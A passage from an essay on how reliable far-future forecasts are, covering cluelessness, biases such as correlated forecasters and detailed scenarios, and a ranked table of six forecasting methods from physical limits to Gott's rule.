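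One response to cluelessness is to choose a single probability anyway and act on it, as Tarsney's model requires, but a different reasonable probability would reverse the conclusion. Another is to put off whatever can't be undone and do more research first, although delay has unforeseeable effects too. A third is to stick to near-term good, but saving a life today also changes the distant future.

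Cluelessness weakens forecasts much less when they don't depend on anyone's choice. The limits on computing and travel, for example, stay the same whichever children are born. Cluelessness most weakens claims that a particular decision this century will make the next billion years better.

### Biases in this subject

Far-future writing grew partly out of fiction, and a detailed story is easier to believe than a bare claim, although every added detail makes the story less likely to come true. A scenario with ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only about a 35% chance of coming true. The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities of ten steps and forget that other routes lead to the same result, which makes almost any outcome seem improbable.

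All the evidence about technological civilisations comes from one planet, and most of it from the past three centuries. Without a second case to compare, nobody can tell whether those centuries are typical of young civilisations or an extraordinary burst that never happens twice.

The forecasters know one another, too. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg, Armstrong, Ord and Drexler all worked, and Hanson was a research associate there. Many of them assume that minds can run on any suitable hardware and that technology will eventually mature. Agreement between their papers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If n forecasters make errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

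n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people count as fewer than two. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the disagreement was random. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody shares. The group does at least criticise itself, as when Hanson helped to write the main reply to Sandberg's case for sleeping until the universe is cold.

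*AGI and Lock-in* gives at least a 20% chance that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and MacAskill says a third of the variance in the future's value will be settled this century. Nobody will ever check these estimates against what happens, so either could be wrong by a factor of ten without its author finding out. They are still useful for showing what someone thinks and for exposing contradictions, but they shouldn't be confused with a weather forecaster's 20%, which can be tested against thousands of past days.

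Professional interest might also bias forecasts, since people who study a danger gain attention by exaggerating it. Tetlock and colleagues expected to find this bias among their specialists but didn't. The proliferation specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the other forecasters did. However, they had decades of real cases to learn from, which specialists in galactic civilisations lack.

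The study suggests that rival schools should agree in advance on bets whose outcome would embarrass one side. Some of the disputes here could be the basis for such bets. For example, a bet between Hanson and MacAskill about foom might be settled within a decade.

### Which methods deserve the most trust?

The six main methods can be ranked by how they fail and by whether anyone would notice the failure before relying on them. The ranking is a judgement, and it is least certain in the middle.

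| Rank | Method | How it usually fails | Could anyone notice early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical limits | The physics is incomplete, or someone applies it to the wrong thing | Yes, through measurement |
| 2 | Exploratory engineering | The designer overlooks an obstacle | Often, by building the parts |
| 3 | Selection | Somebody controls which minds reproduce, or too few generations pass | Partly, since the conditions are visible |
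| 4 | What almost any goal requires | Minds turn out to have limited or changing goals | Partly, by studying AI systems |
| 5 | Scenarios | The real future isn't among them | Seldom |
| 6 | Gott's rule | The answer depends on what the forecaster decides to count | Hardly ever |

Even the best method can fail badly. Dyson's plan for thinking forever assumed that cosmic expansion wouldn't speed up, and within twenty years astronomers found that it was speeding up. But they could identify exactly which premise had failed and what followed from it. Gott's rule is harder to test, because when it gives a range from thousands to millions of years, almost nothing in the next century could show that it was wrong.

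Forecasts based on selection are more trustworthy than forecasts based on a mind's goals, because they assume only that a few minds want to spread, while forecasts from goals have to be right about the particular mind. Scenarios rank low as forecasts, but they help find possibilities that the other methods miss.

Most predictions combine several methods, and a prediction can be no more trustworthy than its weakest necessary step. For example, the claim that artificial minds could cross the galaxy within 50 million years assumes only known physics and a working self-replicating probe. Predicting that they will do so also requires predicting choices made over millions of years, and no forecaster has a track record of doing that.
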